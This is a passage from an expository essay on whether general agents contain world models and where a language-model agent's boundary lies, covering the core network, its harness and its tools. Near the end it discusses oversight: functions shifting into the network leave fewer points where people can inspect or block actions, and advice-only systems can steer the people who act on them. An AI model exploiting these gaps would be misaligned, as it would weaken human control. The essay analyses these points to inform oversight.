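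If $\theta=0.7$, the door opens more than 6 times with probability 0.65 and more than 7 times with probability 0.38. The agent therefore presses blue for every $k$ up to 6 and red from 7 upwards. From this switch alone, we can work out that $\theta$ lies between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pushes instead of ten, the range would be about 0.01 wide. This works because the agent can't make these choices well without information about the door. If the agent sometimes picks the slightly worse button, our estimate will be less precise.

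The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) removes this assumption and covers agents that act partly at random. It also shows that the agent can be less general, since goals made of only two subgoals are enough, much like the choice between the two buttons.

Under the earlier theorem about good regulators, even a doorstop has a model, though a trivial one. The new theorems don't apply to a doorstop, because it can't take instructions, or to *E. coli*, unless someone can give it a wide range of goals. They also don't show that some part of a network resembles a map. The information is in the policy as a whole, and a researcher who inspects the weights may not know where to find it.

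*General agents contain world models* compares its result with two older ones. Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a model, and the new theorem derives a model from a policy and a goal. Each requires two of the three, but for a physical system we have at most the policy, so two analysts could describe the same heater controller with different beliefs and stakes.

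The theorems also take the states and actions as given, and recover a model only in those terms. If all the agent's goals concern whether doors are open, we can learn from its choices how likely doors are to open, but nothing about the molecules in the hinges. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about design, that a world model has to capture only the properties relevant to its purpose. So an agent's world model is an abstraction, and the goals we can give the agent determine how much of the model we can recover.

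### Where a language-model agent ends

All these tests require us to know which system we are testing, and for a language-model agent this is harder than it seems. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) divides such an agent into a learned core, a program that runs the core, and tools. The core is the trained network, which turns text into more text. The program writes the prompts, stores the memory, and controls which tools are allowed and when to retry or stop. The tools search the web, run code or control a robot.

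In a typical cycle, the program sends the core a description of the task and the available tools. The core replies with reasoning and a request, such as a search. The program interprets the request, runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the core again. The *Cartesian cut* is the boundary between the core and everything else. Only text in an agreed format crosses it.

Apart from side channels such as timing, the core and the outside world affect each other only through this text, and the log records all of it. The text is therefore nearly an exact Markov blanket, and a much cleaner boundary than a cell membrane. But it separates the core from functions we would normally count as part of an agent, including its long-term memory and its decision to give up. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* contrasts this with brains, where prediction, memory and the control of action are tightly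 connected.

Suppose someone asks an agent to book a train. Each attempt by its neural network succeeds half the time, and the surrounding program makes up to three attempts, so the whole system succeeds 87.5% of the time. The system looks persistent because of three lines of ordinary code that retry after a failure. Removing those lines lowers the success rate to 50% without changing the network. A test of goal-directedness would therefore give quite different results for the network alone and for the whole system.

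A badly designed program can also make a model seem less capable than it is. Small changes to the format of a prompt, the description of a tool or the way the program stores memories can change a model's behaviour considerably, even if the task stays the same, so a minor repair may reveal what the model can do. A model may therefore score low on the tests above because of the program around it.

We can apply Kenton and colleagues' definition to each candidate boundary. Suppose a search tool starts returning the oldest results first. The program's fixed rules don't change, and neither do the weights unless someone retrains the model. But the core may detect the dates in the results and start searching for recent ones, and it can keep doing so as long as the program keeps the earlier results in its prompt. The core and the text in its memory adapt together, so we can reasonably call that combination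 the agent during one conversation, rather than the file of weights or the complete product.

Asking whether a language model's tools are part of the agent is like the old question of whether a stick is part of the person holding it. A calculator is easy to treat as part of the environment. A tool that contains another language model with its own instructions is harder to exclude from the agent. Some designers remove all tools that act on the world, so that the system only gives advice and people decide what to do. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* warns that even then, the system may influence what happens by shaping people's beliefs and options. If people follow its advice without checking it, they are in effect its actuators.

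The boundary between what the network controls and what the program around it controls also moves during development. When developers train a model on the results of long tasks with tools, the network can learn when to stop, which tool to choose and how to recover from errors, all of which the program used to control. The text interface may stay the same while these functions move into the network. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that this shift will continue unless someone resists it, and that it will make behaviour over long tasks more coherent but leave fewer points outside the model at which people can inspect or block what it does.

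Finally, one set of weights may serve thousands of conversations at once, each with its own memory and task. If we draw the boundary around the weights, there is one agent with thousands of unrelated goals. If we draw it around each conversation, there are thousands of agents that respond almost identically to the same text. This is the problem of the laptop and its distant copy on a much larger scale.
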